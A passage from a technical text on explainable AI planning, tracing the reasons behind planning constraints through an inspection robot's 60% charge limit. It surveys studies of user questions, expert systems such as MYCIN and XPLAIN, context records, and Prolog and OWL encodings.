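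The planner's part of the answer is still useful, because it shows which rules need a reason. Krarup, Coles and colleagues, in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, describe a method that starts with a planning problem and a version with an extra constraint, such as a ban on recharging. A program removes details from both versions until their best plans cost the same. Whatever it removed is then a cause of the difference. They score each removal on two measures:

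```
convergence  = 1 - (cost gap after removal / original cost gap)
perturbation = change in the original plan's cost / original cost
```

A removal with a convergence of 1 accounts for the whole difference. A perturbation of 0 means the removal doesn't change the cost of the original plan. If the constrained version has no plan, the method treats the original gap as a very large number.

For the inspection robot, removing the 60% condition gives a 25-minute plan whether or not recharging is allowed, so the convergence is 1. The perturbation is (55 − 25) / 55, or about 0.55. Removing the rule that tank A comes before tank B gives the same scores. The method therefore narrows the supervisor's enquiry to two rules, but the scores don't indicate that one of them protects the robot's escape. Krarup, Coles and colleagues write in a companion paper, *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently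 for Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, that such explanations can reveal hidden preferences and trade-offs in the model. The reason for a trade-off, however, has to come from whoever made it.

Krarup and colleagues also tested whether people explain plans in this way. They gave 20 participants four planning problems and asked two questions about each, which produced 160 explanations. Of these, 151 matched the removal of some detail, and 123 gave a cause rather than only describing how the plans differed. In one problem, a driver has to deliver meat before it spoils, and only small trucks may cross a bridge. In 16 explanations, participants said a large truck couldn't do the job because it was too heavy.

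The researchers could trace 88.3% of the text to the problem descriptions, the plans, the questions or the participants' reasoning. However, they had limited the descriptions to information that would be in the planning model. A participant could point out that the truck was too heavy for the bridge, but couldn't find out who set the weight limit or whether the bridge could bear more. The result therefore doesn't show that a planning model can supply 88% of a full explanation.

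### Do most questions stay inside the model?

A better-known figure of about 90% comes from Krarup and colleagues, who ran a study of questions before developing their method for contrastive explanations. They recruited 15 people without a background in planning and showed each of them animations of three tasks: getting a family across a river, delivering six packages by truck and aeroplane, and having a robot place objects on a grid. The participants watched each video until they ran out of questions. They asked 168 in all:

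| Question | Number |
|---|---|
| Why does the plan use action A, rather than not using it? | 75 |
| Why action A at this point, rather than action B? | 35 |
| Why does the plan not use action A? | 17 |
| Why this order of actions, rather than the reverse? | 10 |
| Why this time or time window? (three types) | 14 |
| Not contrastive, or out of scope | 17 |

The first five rows contain 151 questions (89.9%), all contrastive and local, meaning that they concerned a specific decision in the plan. The last row contains 11 "what" and "how" questions and 6 "why" questions unrelated to planning, such as why a pink square in the animation turned green.

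This is good evidence that people who know the rules of a task ask why the planner did one thing and not another, and it gave the researchers a sensible list of questions to support. It does not show that a planning model can fully answer 90% of operators' questions, partly because the hypothesis was explicitly about users who know the model well. The researchers chose tasks that were easy to understand and described each one in detail. In a river-crossing puzzle, the rules about who may sail the boat are part of the game, so there is little point in asking who authorised them.

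The instructions may also have influenced what participants asked. For the package and grid tasks, which produced 101 of the 168 questions, the researchers told participants to ask only about decisions or actions in the plan. They partly address this concern with the river task, where participants could ask anything and 65 of their 67 questions still began with "why".

But the researchers sorted the questions by their form, such as whether they began with "why". They split each question into a fact and a contrast. If a participant didn't name an alternative, they took the contrast to be that the action didn't happen. "Why recharge?" would therefore count as "Why recharge, rather than not recharging?" The planner can then be run again with the question as a constraint. The figure of 90% measures only how many questions can be handled this way, not whether the answers would satisfy the people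 who asked. In a later test of the whole system, Krarup and colleagues found that users wanted deeper explanations than a highlighted comparison of two plans.

The largest group, with 75 questions, is also the most ambiguous. A new operator who asks "Why recharge?" may never have heard of the 60% rule, while an experienced one may want to know what the rule is for. Krarup and colleagues accept that they "cannot truly know the reason for a user's question about a plan". Similarly, Fox and colleagues say that someone who asks "Why did you do that?" about a long plan may have missed a later step that depends on the action, while someone who asks it about a short plan more likely had another action in mind. Neither paper considers a person who understands the plan but doubts the rule behind it, which may be the most important case in safety-critical work.

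The same paper by Krarup and colleagues gives a reason to expect other questions in practice. When engineers introduced planning software to automate drilling, users at first asked mainly global questions, which concern the model as a whole, to check that they understood the model and that it was correct. They asked about particular actions and alternatives only after they trusted the model. The account is short and gives no counts, but it suggests that the three-video study resembles the later stage of a project. Approvers work mostly in the early stage, and operators may return to it whenever somebody changes the model.

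Whether a question is global or local doesn't determine where its answer can be found. For example, "Which actions need at least 60% charge?" is a global question that anyone can answer by reading the model. Answering a local question such as "Why did the robot set off this morning, when its gauge was faulty?" requires maintenance records.

The household study by Wachowiak and colleagues shows how much the mix of questions depends on the setting. They showed people short videos and written reports of robots doing chores, and collected 1,893 questions. Only 9.8% were why-questions, compared with 93% in the three-video study, and only 28% of the household why-questions named an alternative. The most common type, at 21.4%, was requests for details of what the robot had done.

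Participants also rated how important it was for the robot to be able to answer each question. Questions about potential problems, such as what the robot would do if it dropped something, scored highest, with an estimated average of 4.01 out of 5. Why-questions scored 3.58, the second lowest of the 12 categories. Questions about how the robot knew something made up only 6.4% of the total but scored significantly higher than why-questions, so frequency is a poor guide to which questions a system should handle.

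Household chores are very different from work in a chemical plant, and most of the participants had little experience with robots. Neither study sorted questions by the knowledge needed to answer them, so the share that needs contextual knowledge is unknown. An organisation that wants to know that share for its own operators would have to collect their questions and apply the test to each one.

### Question lists from related fields

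Researchers in neighbouring fields have made their own lists of what planners should explain, mostly by asking experts. Motion planning works out how a robot should move, for example how its arm can reach a shelf without hitting a table. In *How experts explain motion planner output*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues surveyed 29 specialists and found five things that need explaining: failure to find a motion, an unexpected motion, a long computation, a high cost, and a conflict between constraints.

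These experts wanted to know what lay behind the first cause they were given. When told that a failure came from a conflict between limits on speed, target position and collisions, three of them asked why those limits conflicted. One remarked that runtime "is usually a symptom, not a cause". Yet their own explanations went no deeper than the problem and the algorithm. They mentioned obstacles, badly chosen weights and software bugs, but never why somebody had imposed a speed limit. Their background probably explains this. Nearly all worked or studied at universities, and they mainly wanted explanations for debugging, so they could often change an inconvenient limit themselves, unlike an operator who has to respect a limit set by someone else.

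The list that Brandao and colleagues compiled for multi-robot route planning is closer to daily operations. They held four interviews and had ten experts fill in a questionnaire, then grouped the resulting questions by whether they concern the plan, the metric, consistency over many problems, the algorithm or the design of the system. Consistency questions are easy to misjudge. For example, an operator might ask why the inspection robot always recharges after tank A. Today's model is enough to explain today's recharge, but a robot that started with 80% charge would have 60% left after tank A and could go straight to tank B. Because the operator asked about "always", the answer also depends on the starting charge on other days, which is in the plant's logs.

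Some explanations on this list also involve knowledge from outside the model, including incorrect information, robots that stopped because of a technical failure, and robots that moved more slowly than expected. But Brandao and colleagues rewrote every question that didn't begin with "why" so that it did. For example, "What should I change about the input to get behavior X" became a question about why X had not happened. The questions on the list may therefore not be worded as people originally asked them.

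Baier and colleagues propose the broadest division of explanations, which can be about the sequence of decisions, the algorithm, or the environment as the system represents it, including any discrepancies between that representation and reality. The environment category can include doubts about input facts and current conditions. They call for a single taxonomy covering planning, robotics and machine learning.

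All these lists sort questions by topic or wording, which helps developers decide what to build. They don't show which source holds the answer, which is what someone answering a question most needs to know, since questions on the same topic can need different sources. For example, "Why did the robot turn back?" is about an unexpected motion whether the reason is an obstacle in the model or a phone call from the control room. Only the household list has an entry for who may give a robot orders, and none has one for who may waive a rule.

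### Sorting an incoming question

The following procedure applies the test. A person can follow it by hand, and it could also serve as a specification for software that routes questions.

1. **Find out what the person wants to know.** Ask what they expected to happen and what sort of answer would satisfy them. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest collecting such sample answers in future studies, because they sometimes had to infer what a participant meant.
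2. **Draft a full answer and split it into separate statements.** Leave gaps for anything unknown.
3. **Test each statement.** Try to describe a situation with the same model, plan and search record in which the statement would be false. If there is one, the statement needs outside knowledge. If not, have the planning software compute it.
4. **Find the right source for each contextual statement.** The six kinds of question point to different people. A number may lead to the hazard analysts, a doubtful reading to the maintenance team, and a missing option to the model builder.
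5. **Check what the person could do with the answer.** If they are able to change or override a rule, include the reason for the rule and who may waive it, even if they didn't ask.
6. **Admit what nobody knows.** If there is no source for a statement, tell the person so, and don't let software fill the gap with a guess.

When it is unclear whether a statement needs outside knowledge, it is safer to assume that it does. Wrongly assuming this leads to an unnecessary phone call, whereas wrongly assuming that it doesn't gives the operator a correct statement about the model instead of the reason they needed, and they may act on it.

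Suppose an operator with the power to override the limit asks, "Why is it charging when it still has half its battery?" On being asked, the operator explains that they expected the robot to go straight to tank B. A draft answer might contain these statements:

| Statement | Could it be false with the same files? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The planner expected 50% charge after tank A | No | Planning model and plan |
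| The model requires 60% for tank B | No | Planning model |
| The 60% covers the trip, an escape route and sensor error | Yes | Hazard analysis |
| The west exit is still closed, so the long escape route still applies | Yes | Control room |
| Only the safety manager may waive the limit | Yes | Plant's safety rules |

A planner's explanation software could produce the first two statements within seconds, and they would answer the operator's question as worded. The operator needs the other three before deciding whether to send the robot.

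## Deciding what to record and where to keep it

An operator can learn the hazard analysts' reasons only if somebody recorded them. The builders of expert systems, programs that give advice by applying human specialists' rules, ran into this problem in the 1970s.

### The tetracycline rule

MYCIN, a Stanford expert system, advised doctors on treating infections. One of its rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. MYCIN applied the rule correctly but had no information about this reason. William Clancey joined the project in 1975 and was soon puzzling over the rule. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he knew what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct.

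The gap became a practical problem when Clancey worked on GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students from MYCIN's rules. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article by Clancey, describes the problem. If MYCIN asked for a fact about a patient and the user typed "WHY", it named the rule that needed the fact and the conclusion the rule would support. This is like telling the operator that the robot recharges because tank B requires 60%. MYCIN gave no answer to a student who wanted to know why the rule itself was right.

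Knowing the reason also lets practising doctors recognise when to break the rule. Clancey points out that a doctor may have to prescribe tetracycline and accept the stained teeth if an infection might kill the child.

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares such programs to a cook who can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. Swartout's remedy was to keep the knowledge that goes into writing the recipe. The test case was a program that advised on digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its toxic dose. XPLAIN generated much of this program from two collections of knowledge, one of medical facts and one of general principles of treatment, and kept a trace of how it derived each step:

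1. The facts included that too much digitalis can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm, and that low potassium can contribute to the same rhythm.
2. One principle was that if a patient has a condition that adds to a drug's dangerous effect, the program should reduce the dose.
3. XPLAIN matched the principle to the facts and wrote a step that checks the patient's potassium and lowers the dose if it is low.

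When a doctor asked why the program was requesting the potassium level, it could give this whole chain of reasoning. The older, hand-written version could only list the goals it was working on.

Writing down the principles also exposed a mistake in the older program, which treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as making patients more sensitive to digitalis. Myxedema didn't fit the principle, so the developers went back to the medical literature and found that the disease instead slows the kidneys' removal of digitalis. The drug then builds up in the body, which calls for a different correction.

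XPLAIN was much weaker at explaining numbers. When it needed a numerical constant, it prompted the developer to enter one. Its explanation of a reduced dose shows 0.25 multiplied by 0.8 because the patient's calcium is high, but gives no reason for the 0.8. A developer could have entered the robot's 60% in the same way.

### What a planner can recover by itself

In *Rationale in planning*, Polyak and Tate (1998) divide the reasons behind a plan into causality, dependencies and decisions. A planner can recover most of the causality and dependencies, but only part of the decisions.

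| Kind of reason | Example from the robot's plan | Can the planner recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Causality: what an action makes possible | Recharging provides the 60% that tank B requires | Yes, from the model and the plan |
| Dependencies: what else must change if one choice changes | If the charger fails, the tank B inspection is lost but tank A is unaffected | Largely, by logging the search or analysing the finished plan |
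| Decisions: which options somebody considered, and why they chose one | The analysts chose 60 and not 50 | Only for choices the planner made itself |

Records of which steps depend on which choices are useful when a plan fails halfway. Polyak and Tate describe a 1975 system in which a robot had to push two boxes together. If the robot found a door locked on the way, the system could use these records to discard the steps that relied on that door and keep the rest. A later system, PRIAR, worked out the dependencies after planning had finished.

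A planner can also log its own decisions, though the reasons may be dull, such as always taking the first item in a queue. But it has no record of decisions people made before the search began. Polyak and Tate found that researchers had paid less attention to decisions than to the other two kinds of reason, and that tools for building planning models left out the alternatives people had considered. They wanted model builders to record reasons from the start. The field still doesn't treat this as a topic in its own right. ICAPS's *Knowledge Engineering for Planning and Scheduling (KEPS 2025)*, the call for papers for a workshop on building and maintaining planning models, lists 17 topics. These include validating and reusing models, but not recording the reasons behind them.

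### Model, record or person

A model builder who finds missing knowledge can add it to the planning model, keep it in a separate record linked to the model, or name a person who will answer questions about it.

The model is the right place if the planner should choose differently when the knowledge changes. Suppose the hazard analysts worked out that the robot needs only 10 points to escape when the west exit is open. The limit would then be 50, and the condition for inspecting tank B could become:

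```
(at start (or (>= (charge ?r) 60)
              (and (west-exit-open)
                   (>= (charge ?r) 50))))
```

If the exit were open, the planner would send the robot straight from tank A to tank B and save 30 minutes, and no one would have to review the limit.

But somebody would now have to enter the state of the exit before every run, and a wrong entry would remove part of the reserve. Extra facts can also slow down the search. A fact that stays the same throughout the plan, like the state of the exit, adds little, but each yes-or-no fact that actions can change may double the number of possible states. According to Clancey's 1993 notes, if a programmer replaces a general rule with the exact conditions for using it, the program also has more to check and may not apply the rule in a situation that nobody listed. For example, if scaffolding blocked the west exit while it was officially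 open, the refined limit would not protect the robot, although the simple limit of 60 would.

It is also hard to know when to stop adding to the model. Swartout gives the example of a program that recommends giving a dose of digitalis at two in the morning. Programmers could add information about sleeping hours, but the program might then contain more about hospital procedure than about digitalis. Swartout preferred to have the program report to the doctor that a few hours either way would make no difference.

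The planner doesn't have to process a linked record, so the record can hold a calculation, a rejected option or a doubt without affecting the search. The main drawback is that someone has to keep the record up to date. Swartout criticised explanations that programmers write in advance and attach to parts of a program, because someone can change the code without changing the text. At the plant, an engineer could raise the limit to 65 and leave a record whose figures add up to 60. After the Ariane 5 failure, ESA published recommendations that included giving justification documents the same attention as code and finding better ways to keep the two consistent. XPLAIN reduced this problem by generating the program from the reasons behind it, but a plant would have to rebuild its planning model from scratch to do the same.

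Some questions need a person because they involve judgement or conditions that change quickly. Nobody can record in advance whether tonight's inspection is urgent enough to let the robot leave with 55%. NASA's *STS Operational Flight Rules*, a rulebook for the Space Shuttle, gave the name, building and telephone number of the person who took questions about it. Naming a contact takes almost no effort, but it fails if that person is asleep, leaves or forgets. Even when the contacts are available, they may need a long time to explain. When Clancey's group reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new system, they needed many hours with the people who had written the rules to untangle them. A plant should therefore name a post and a deputy rather than one individual, and it should record the answer to any question that is likely to come up again.

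For the robot, the choices might look like this:

| Knowledge | Where to keep it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The trip to tank B uses 25 points | Planning model | The planner calculates with it |
| What the 60% consists of | Linked record | People need it to review or waive the limit |
| Engineers rejected battery swaps because of sparks | Linked record | The planner has no use for an option it must never take |
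| Whether the west exit is closed now | Control room | It can change without notice |
| Whether one trip may start at 55% | Safety manager | It takes judgement and authority |

The 25 points will appear in both the action's effect and the breakdown of the 60%. A model and its records are most likely to become inconsistent where they duplicate information like this, so the record should identify the line in the model that it repeats.

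### When to stop asking why

Every recorded reason raises another question. "Why 60%?" leads to "Why 20 points for the escape route?", then to "Why is the west exit closed?" Clancey found the same with tetracycline, where a full explanation soon gets into chemical bonding. In practice, people stop asking when an explanation connects to something familiar. Most reasons for withholding an antibiotic come down to an unwanted change in the body. Blackened teeth are one such change, and nobody needs to ask why they are unwanted.

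This describes when people stop asking, but in safety-critical work they may stop too soon. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by remembering that bacteria eat glucose. Clancey notes that biologists have discredited this explanation, but it still helps people remember the rule. An operator might likewise stop asking after hearing that recharging spares the battery.

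A safer rule is to end the explanation at a source that has the authority to settle the question, and whose authority the questioner accepts. For an operator, this will usually be the hazard analysis. An approver has to judge that analysis, so they will also want to see the length of the escape route and how fast the robot uses charge. A longer explanation is unlikely to help someone who doesn't accept the source. They need to speak to whoever can reopen the analysis.

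Authoritative sources can still be wrong. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that project partners at several contractual levels had jointly agreed which variables to leave unprotected. An engineer who asked about that choice could have received a faulty answer from a source with full authority. A record therefore needs to include enough of the reasoning for a reviewer to check it, even if most operators will never read that far. ESA recommends reviewers from outside the project who examine the substance of the arguments, not merely whether the checks were carried out.

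### Collecting reasons while building the model

The cheapest time to ask for a reason is when somebody adds an element to the model, because the person who chose it is present and still remembers the alternatives. The following procedure can be part of the work of building the model:

1. **List the elements.** Include every constraint, number, goal and weight, where a weight sets how much one objective counts against another. Add the deliberate omissions, such as the missing battery swap, which nobody can find later by reading the file.
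2. **Ask what each one is for.** Useful questions are what would go wrong if it were higher, lower or absent, what else the person considered, and when they would break the rule. Ask where the information came from, too.
3. **Split up combined numbers.** MYCIN attached a number to each conclusion, and Clancey found that in causal rules it generally mixed how strongly the evidence pointed to a disease with how important it was to consider that disease when choosing treatment. The robot's 60% combines three quantities, and each can change separately.
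4. **Accept "no reason" as an answer.** MYCIN tried its rules in the order in which people had typed them in. Anyone who looked for a medical reason behind that order would have had to invent one.
5. **Rank the elements.** Put those that could cause the most harm if they were wrong first. Among elements with similar hazards, start with those that most often shape plans.
6. **Write the records in that order** and have each source check what the model builder wrote.

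Engineers can measure how often an element shapes plans by changing it, running the planner on a representative set of tasks and counting the plans that change. They should try both raising and lowering numbers. If someone had mistyped the limit as 40, lowering it further would not change the robot's plan, which might make the number seem unimportant, but raising it to 60 would bring back the recharge. Hazard has to come first in the ranking because a limit that is too loose may not affect any plan until there is an accident.

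Applied to some of the robot's elements, the ranking might begin like this:

| Element | Harm if it is wrong | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 60% charge for tank B | The robot may be unable to escape | Lowering it to 50 removes the recharge |
| Tank A before tank B | Unknown, because nobody has given a reason | Dropping it saves 30 minutes |
| Starting charge of 70% | The robot may set off with too little charge | Raising it to 80 removes the recharge |
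| Recharging takes 30 minutes | Inspections run late | Changes only the finishing time |

The order rule deserves its high ranking. It might prevent contamination between the tanks, or it might be somebody's habit. Dropping it would save half an hour, so an operator will eventually ask to do so. Until somebody finds the reason for the rule, the plant should assume that it matters for safety.

Some reasons need only a short entry. Clancey sorted the justifications for MYCIN's rules into four kinds: identifying properties, causes, everyday facts and definitions. Only the causal rules needed much explanation. Similarly, one line is enough to record that the robot must be at the charger to recharge.

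There is little direct evidence on whether this effort is worthwhile in planning. Polyak and Tate cite a project called Remap, which tracked the reasons behind the specification of a transaction-processing system. Its researchers reported that better quality and fewer costly errors outweighed the cost of recording. This result is encouraging, but it comes from software engineering, and the researchers were assessing their own system.

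### The context record

A context record ties one element of the planning model to its reason, source, owner and conditions of validity. It needs eight fields, shown here with entries for the 60% limit:

| Field | What it contains | Entry for the 60% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Element | The exact part of the model | `(>= (charge ?r) 60)` in `inspect-tank-b` |
| Reason | Why it is there and has this value | 25 points for the round trip, 20 for the long escape route, 15 for sensor error |
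| Source | The document, measurement or person behind the reason | The plant's hazard analysis |
| Owner | Who must keep the record correct | The lead hazard analyst |
| Scope | Where the element applies | This robot, on trips to tank B |
| Validity conditions | What must remain true for the reason to hold | The west exit is closed, the trip uses 25 points, and the sensor is accurate to within 15 |
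| Confidence | How well the evidence supports the reason | Trip and sensor figures measured; escape figure estimated from the length of the route |
| Who may waive it | Who can allow an exception | Only the safety manager |

A deliberate omission has no line in the model, so its record should point to the nearest related element, which for the battery swap is the recharge action. A spreadsheet is enough to start with. Engineers can also write the fields in a form that a computer can check, or include them in a safety argument.

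The validity conditions cover the case of the heavier camera. An engineer who changes the action's effect from 25 to 30 can see that one condition no longer holds and get the new limit, 65, from the breakdown.

A similar entry could have helped with the alignment routine that Ariane 5 inherited. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, launch teams had used the routine's extra running time once, in 1989, to avoid a new alignment that would have taken 45 minutes or more. The entry could have stated that the extra running time was valid only for rockets with the older countdown sequence. Someone would still have had to read the entry when reusing the software for Ariane 5.

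Filling in the scope can reveal gaps in the model. The 60% limit applies to tank B, while tank A requires only the 20 points that its inspection uses. The way out from tank A may be short, or nobody may have considered it. This seems not to matter under today's plan, in which the robot leaves tank A with 50%, but if someone reversed the order of the tanks, the robot would finish at tank A with 25%. The board wanted to require a declaration of such limits for every mission-critical device.

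The confidence field keeps readers from mistaking a provisional figure for an established one. In its rules for a vehicle that trained astronauts to land on the Moon, NASA underlined every interim or unconfirmed limit until the responsible agency confirmed it. Under a more detailed NASA checklist for writing requirements, an engineer who has to use a best estimate should mark it as unresolved and give the reasoning behind it, what remains to be done, who will do it and by when. The robot's escape figure could have an entry like this until somebody drives the route and measures the charge used.

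The limit's owner and the person who may waive it have different powers. The lead hazard analyst can correct the 60% limit for every future trip, while the safety manager can allow one trip below it. If the record doesn't distinguish these powers, a one-off exception could become the new limit.

### Missing and invented reasons

Experts can't always say why they follow a rule. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed in and used, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't describing steps they consciously followed. According to Clancey, the intermediate reasoning steps stay the same from case to case, so an experienced doctor doesn't need to go through them.

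This limits what interviews can achieve, but a context record only has to show what supports the 60%, not what the analyst was thinking. If the analyst can't explain the 20 points for the escape route, someone can measure the route. Asking about exceptions may work better than asking for a justification. A doctor who can't explain the tetracycline rule may still know when to ignore it, and the exception points to what the rule protects. If no reason can be found, the record should list the reason as unknown and name someone to investigate.

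The other danger is that people supply a convincing reason afterwards. Clancey originally thought of justifications as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. By 1993, he regarded them as design rationales and accepted that people could produce any number of rationalisations for or against a rule as circumstances changed. He proposed that a rationale should cite what went wrong when the previous version was used. "We raised the limit from 50 after the robot returned with less charge than expected" is harder to make up than "60% provides a suitable safety margin", because a reviewer can look for the earlier version and the incident report.

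The source field should therefore include the reason's date and whether someone wrote it at the time of the decision or reconstructed it later. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board used the word "presumably" to mark its reconstruction of why engineers had kept the alignment setting.

A reconstructed reason can still be useful. If a new analysis confirms that the robot needs 60%, an operator can rely on the result tonight, whatever the original analysts were thinking. But an investigator judging whether those analysts acted responsibly can't use the new analysis as evidence of what they knew.

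## Formal encodings: ontologies, logical rules and provenance

The context record for the 60% limit lists the closed west exit as one of its validity conditions. If the exit reopens, somebody has to remember that the record mentions it, find the record and redo the calculation. That is easy with one exit and one limit, but in a plant with hundreds of limits, doors and instruments, people will eventually miss an update.

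A formal encoding expresses the record in a language with fixed rules of inference, so a program can derive the 60% from its parts, report any disagreement between that number and the planning model, and list everything that depends on the exit. However, somebody has to state each reason precisely enough for a program to use. This takes longer than typing a sentence into a spreadsheet, and hazard analysts may need a specialist's help.

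### Writing the limit as a sum

In Prolog, a programming language made of facts and rules, the record might look like this:

```
trip_charge(25).
sensor_margin(15).
west_exit(closed).

escape_allowance(20) :- west_exit(closed).
escape_allowance(5)  :- west_exit(open).

charge_limit(L) :- trip_charge(T), escape_allowance(E),
                   sensor_margin(S), L is T + E + S.
```

The first three lines are premises, facts that the program takes as given. The sign `:-` means "if", so the next line sets the escape allowance at 20 points if the west exit is closed. The allowance for an open exit is 5 points instead of the earlier rough figure of 10, because we suppose the analysts have since driven the short route and measured it.

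The program derives a limit of 60 from these lines and can list the premises it used. If someone has mistyped the limit in the planning model as 40, comparing the two numbers exposes the mistake, which neither plan validation nor a proof of optimality could do. The comparison also shows when a heavier camera has made the limit out of date. But the comparison is reliable only if the premises are correct. If the analysts underestimated the long escape route, the program will derive a limit that is too low, and a planning model with the same wrong number will pass the comparison.

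### Linking the limit to hazards and equipment

Nothing in those rules marks the 60% as a safety matter. An ontology, a formal vocabulary of classes and relations over which a computer can draw inferences, can add this. In OWL, the standard ontology language for the web, an engineer could write the following, with a vocabulary invented for this plant:

```
Class: SafetyLimit
  EquivalentTo: Constraint and (protectsAgainst some Hazard)
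  SubClassOf: waivableBy only SafetyManager

Individual: robot-stranded-in-emergency
  Types: Hazard

Individual: charge-limit-tank-b
  Types: Constraint
  Facts: appliesTo inspect-tank-b,
         protectsAgainst robot-stranded-in-emergency,
         assumes west-exit-closed,
         dependsOn charge-sensor
```

A reasoner, a program that draws inferences from an ontology, can conclude that the charge limit is a safety limit even though nobody labeled it as one. Software that finds conflicts between requirements could then mark the 60% limit as a safety limit instead of giving it the same status as an operator's passing wish never to recharge. A maintenance engineer can also follow the links in reverse to find every limit that depends on the charge sensor's accuracy before replacing the sensor.

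OWL can mislead people who expect it to work like a database. Suppose an ontology states that only safety managers may waive the charge limit, and someone records that the shift supervisor may waive it. The reasoner will infer that this supervisor is a safety manager. It will report a contradiction only if the ontology also states that no shift supervisor is a safety manager.

Under the open-world assumption, a reasoner treats a missing fact as unknown, not false. This can be helpful in safety work. If nobody has recorded why tank A comes before tank B, the reasoner will not conclude that the order has nothing to do with safety, but it will not report the missing reason either. To find such gaps, an engineer has to search the stored facts directly for constraints with no link to a hazard.

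### Generating the planning model from the ontology

An ontology maintained separately from the planning model can become inconsistent with it. Behnke, Ponomaryov and colleagues avoid this in *Coherence Across Components in Cognitive Systems* by automatically generating the planning model from the ontology, along with the basic structure of the dialogue with the user and part of the explanations. Their system, developed mainly at Ulm University, plans fitness training, and its single OWL ontology describes the exercises, the muscles they use and the aims of training.

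The software explains a plan in two stages. If a user asks why they have to do a runner's calf stretch, it first traces the plan with the proof method of Seegebarth and colleagues. The stretch warms up a calf muscle that skip-rope jumping needs, the jumping is part of a lower body workout, and the workout is part of stamina training. An explanation from the plan alone would end there, because the planner takes it as given that this workout counts as stamina training.

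The user can then ask why it counts, and the software answers from the reasoner's derivation. The workout includes skip-rope jumping, which is an aerobic exercise, and anything that includes an aerobic exercise has stamina as an intended outcome. This is close to what an answer to "Why 60%?" requires, because it justifies something the planner only applies. But the derivation ends at a statement that somebody entered, and offers no evidence that aerobic exercise improves stamina. Similarly, an ontology for the robot would need a link to the hazard analysis to support the 20 points.

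The ontology has 1,230 concepts, about half of them from a medical vocabulary, and 2,903 axioms (its basic statements). A laptop derived the full planning model in only 3.6 seconds. This increased the number of tasks from 310 to 471 and added hundreds of ways to break large tasks into smaller ones.

Expressing planning knowledge in OWL was harder. OWL can't represent the order of tasks in general, so Behnke and colleagues write it in a notation that has no effect on the reasoner's conclusions. In the simpler of their two encodings, preconditions are plain text that the reasoner can't analyse. OWL also makes an open-world assumption, so if an engineer defines a lower body workout as one that includes skip-rope jumping and a stationary bike, the reasoner also classifies a workout that adds push-ups as lower body. To exclude it, the engineer has to add that the workout includes only those two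 exercises.

For the inspection robot, a generator could write the line `(>= (charge ?r) 60)` from the three quantities, so the planning model and its explanation would always agree. Swartout's XPLAIN worked on the same principle. But an edit meant to improve an explanation could then change what the robot does, so the plant would have to control changes to the ontology as strictly as changes to the planning model.

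### Reusing a general vocabulary

A plant can take some of its vocabulary from an existing ontology. Muppasani, Gupta and colleagues (2025) offer an open ontology of planning in *Building a planning ontology to represent and exploit planning knowledge*, with 19 classes and 25 relations that cover domains, problems, plans and planners. They designed it to help users answer ten questions, such as which actions a domain contains and which planners suit it. None of these questions is about why a constraint exists or who set it, so a plant would have to add classes for hazards, sources and owners.

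The ontology can store an explanation of a plan or an action, which a short database query can retrieve. Retrieval is fast and predictable, but Swartout's criticism of prewritten explanations applies, because nothing updates the stored text when the limit changes. Other queries collect an action's preconditions and effects and put them into sentence templates, so those answers change with the model.

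Muppasani and colleagues asked people to rate the explanations for helpfulness and clarity and received 10 responses. Explanations of whole plans averaged 4.20 out of 5, those of specific actions 3.93, and those of actions the planner had not chosen 3.73. The participants were computer science students and researchers who already understood planning, so the scores are weak evidence of how plant operators would respond.

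Another way to share the work is to attach explanations to structures that recur in many planning models. Lindsay's *Using Generic Subproblems for Understanding and Answering Queries in XAIP* describes software that recognises such structures by a "fingerprint". For example, a mover is anything that can keep going from one location to another, and a portable object alternates between being at a location and being in a mover. Once the software finds this pattern, it can use concepts that have no name in the model, such as a route or the allocation of packages to trucks.

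In one of Lindsay's examples, a robot can't reach its goal because a location on the way is locked. An older method reports only that the task would be solvable if the location were open. An explanation that uses the concepts of routes and keys could add that the location is on the path to the goal and that the robot can't reach the key. The concepts also help to interpret questions. When a user asked why a robot had made one move and not another, the software asked whether the user meant to compare two whole routes.

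Lindsay had built only preliminary versions for movement and transport, and lists numeric resources such as battery charge as future work. A concept of reserve would be useful for the inspection robot. Software that recognised that a trip uses 25 points of charge but requires 60 could prompt the model builder to explain the other 35. It would not find the reason itself, because it analyses only the model's structure.

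### Comparing two plans

An ontology can also describe finished plans, so that a program can explain why one is preferable. Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025), in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, give each plan three qualities: its cost, its expected duration and its number of tasks. A set of rules then compares two plans:

1. For each quality, the rules compare the two values and record which is better. Lower is better for all three.
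2. They turn each result into a relation between the plans, such as "is cheaper than", "is faster than" or "is shorter than".
3. If one plan is better in every quality, they add that it "is better than" the other.

In one example, someone asks a robot for a drink. Bringing tea is the better plan because it takes 6 tasks and 27 seconds at a cost of 27, while cola takes 8 tasks and 59 seconds at a cost of 59. The rules are written in Prolog because OWL can't compare two numbers, and for the same reason it couldn't add up the robot's 60%.

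The result depends on which qualities somebody chose to compare. Suppose the plant compares the inspection robot's present plan with the direct trip from tank A to tank B. The direct plan has two tasks instead of three and takes 25 minutes instead of 55. If cost is also measured in minutes, the direct plan is better on every quality and the program rates it as better overall, although it breaks the 60% limit. The method assumes that both plans are valid, so somebody would have to lower the limit before comparing them, which is when an operator most needs to hear about safety.

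Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues point out that users can add qualities, such as the expected risk of injury. The plant could add the charge left after tank B, which is at least 35% with the recharge and 25% without it. The qualities would then conflict, and the rules produce no verdict when they do. This is good because a person then has to weigh half an hour against the extra charge. An engineer could instead give each quality a weight and have the program choose, but the weights would also need justification.

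To put the comparison into words, an algorithm named ACXON works through the stored facts:

1. It collects facts about the two plans at one of three levels of detail. The lowest level has only direct relations between the plans, such as "is faster than". The next adds each plan's tasks and qualities, and the highest adds facts about those, such as the value of a cost.
2. It deletes facts that are the same for both plans.
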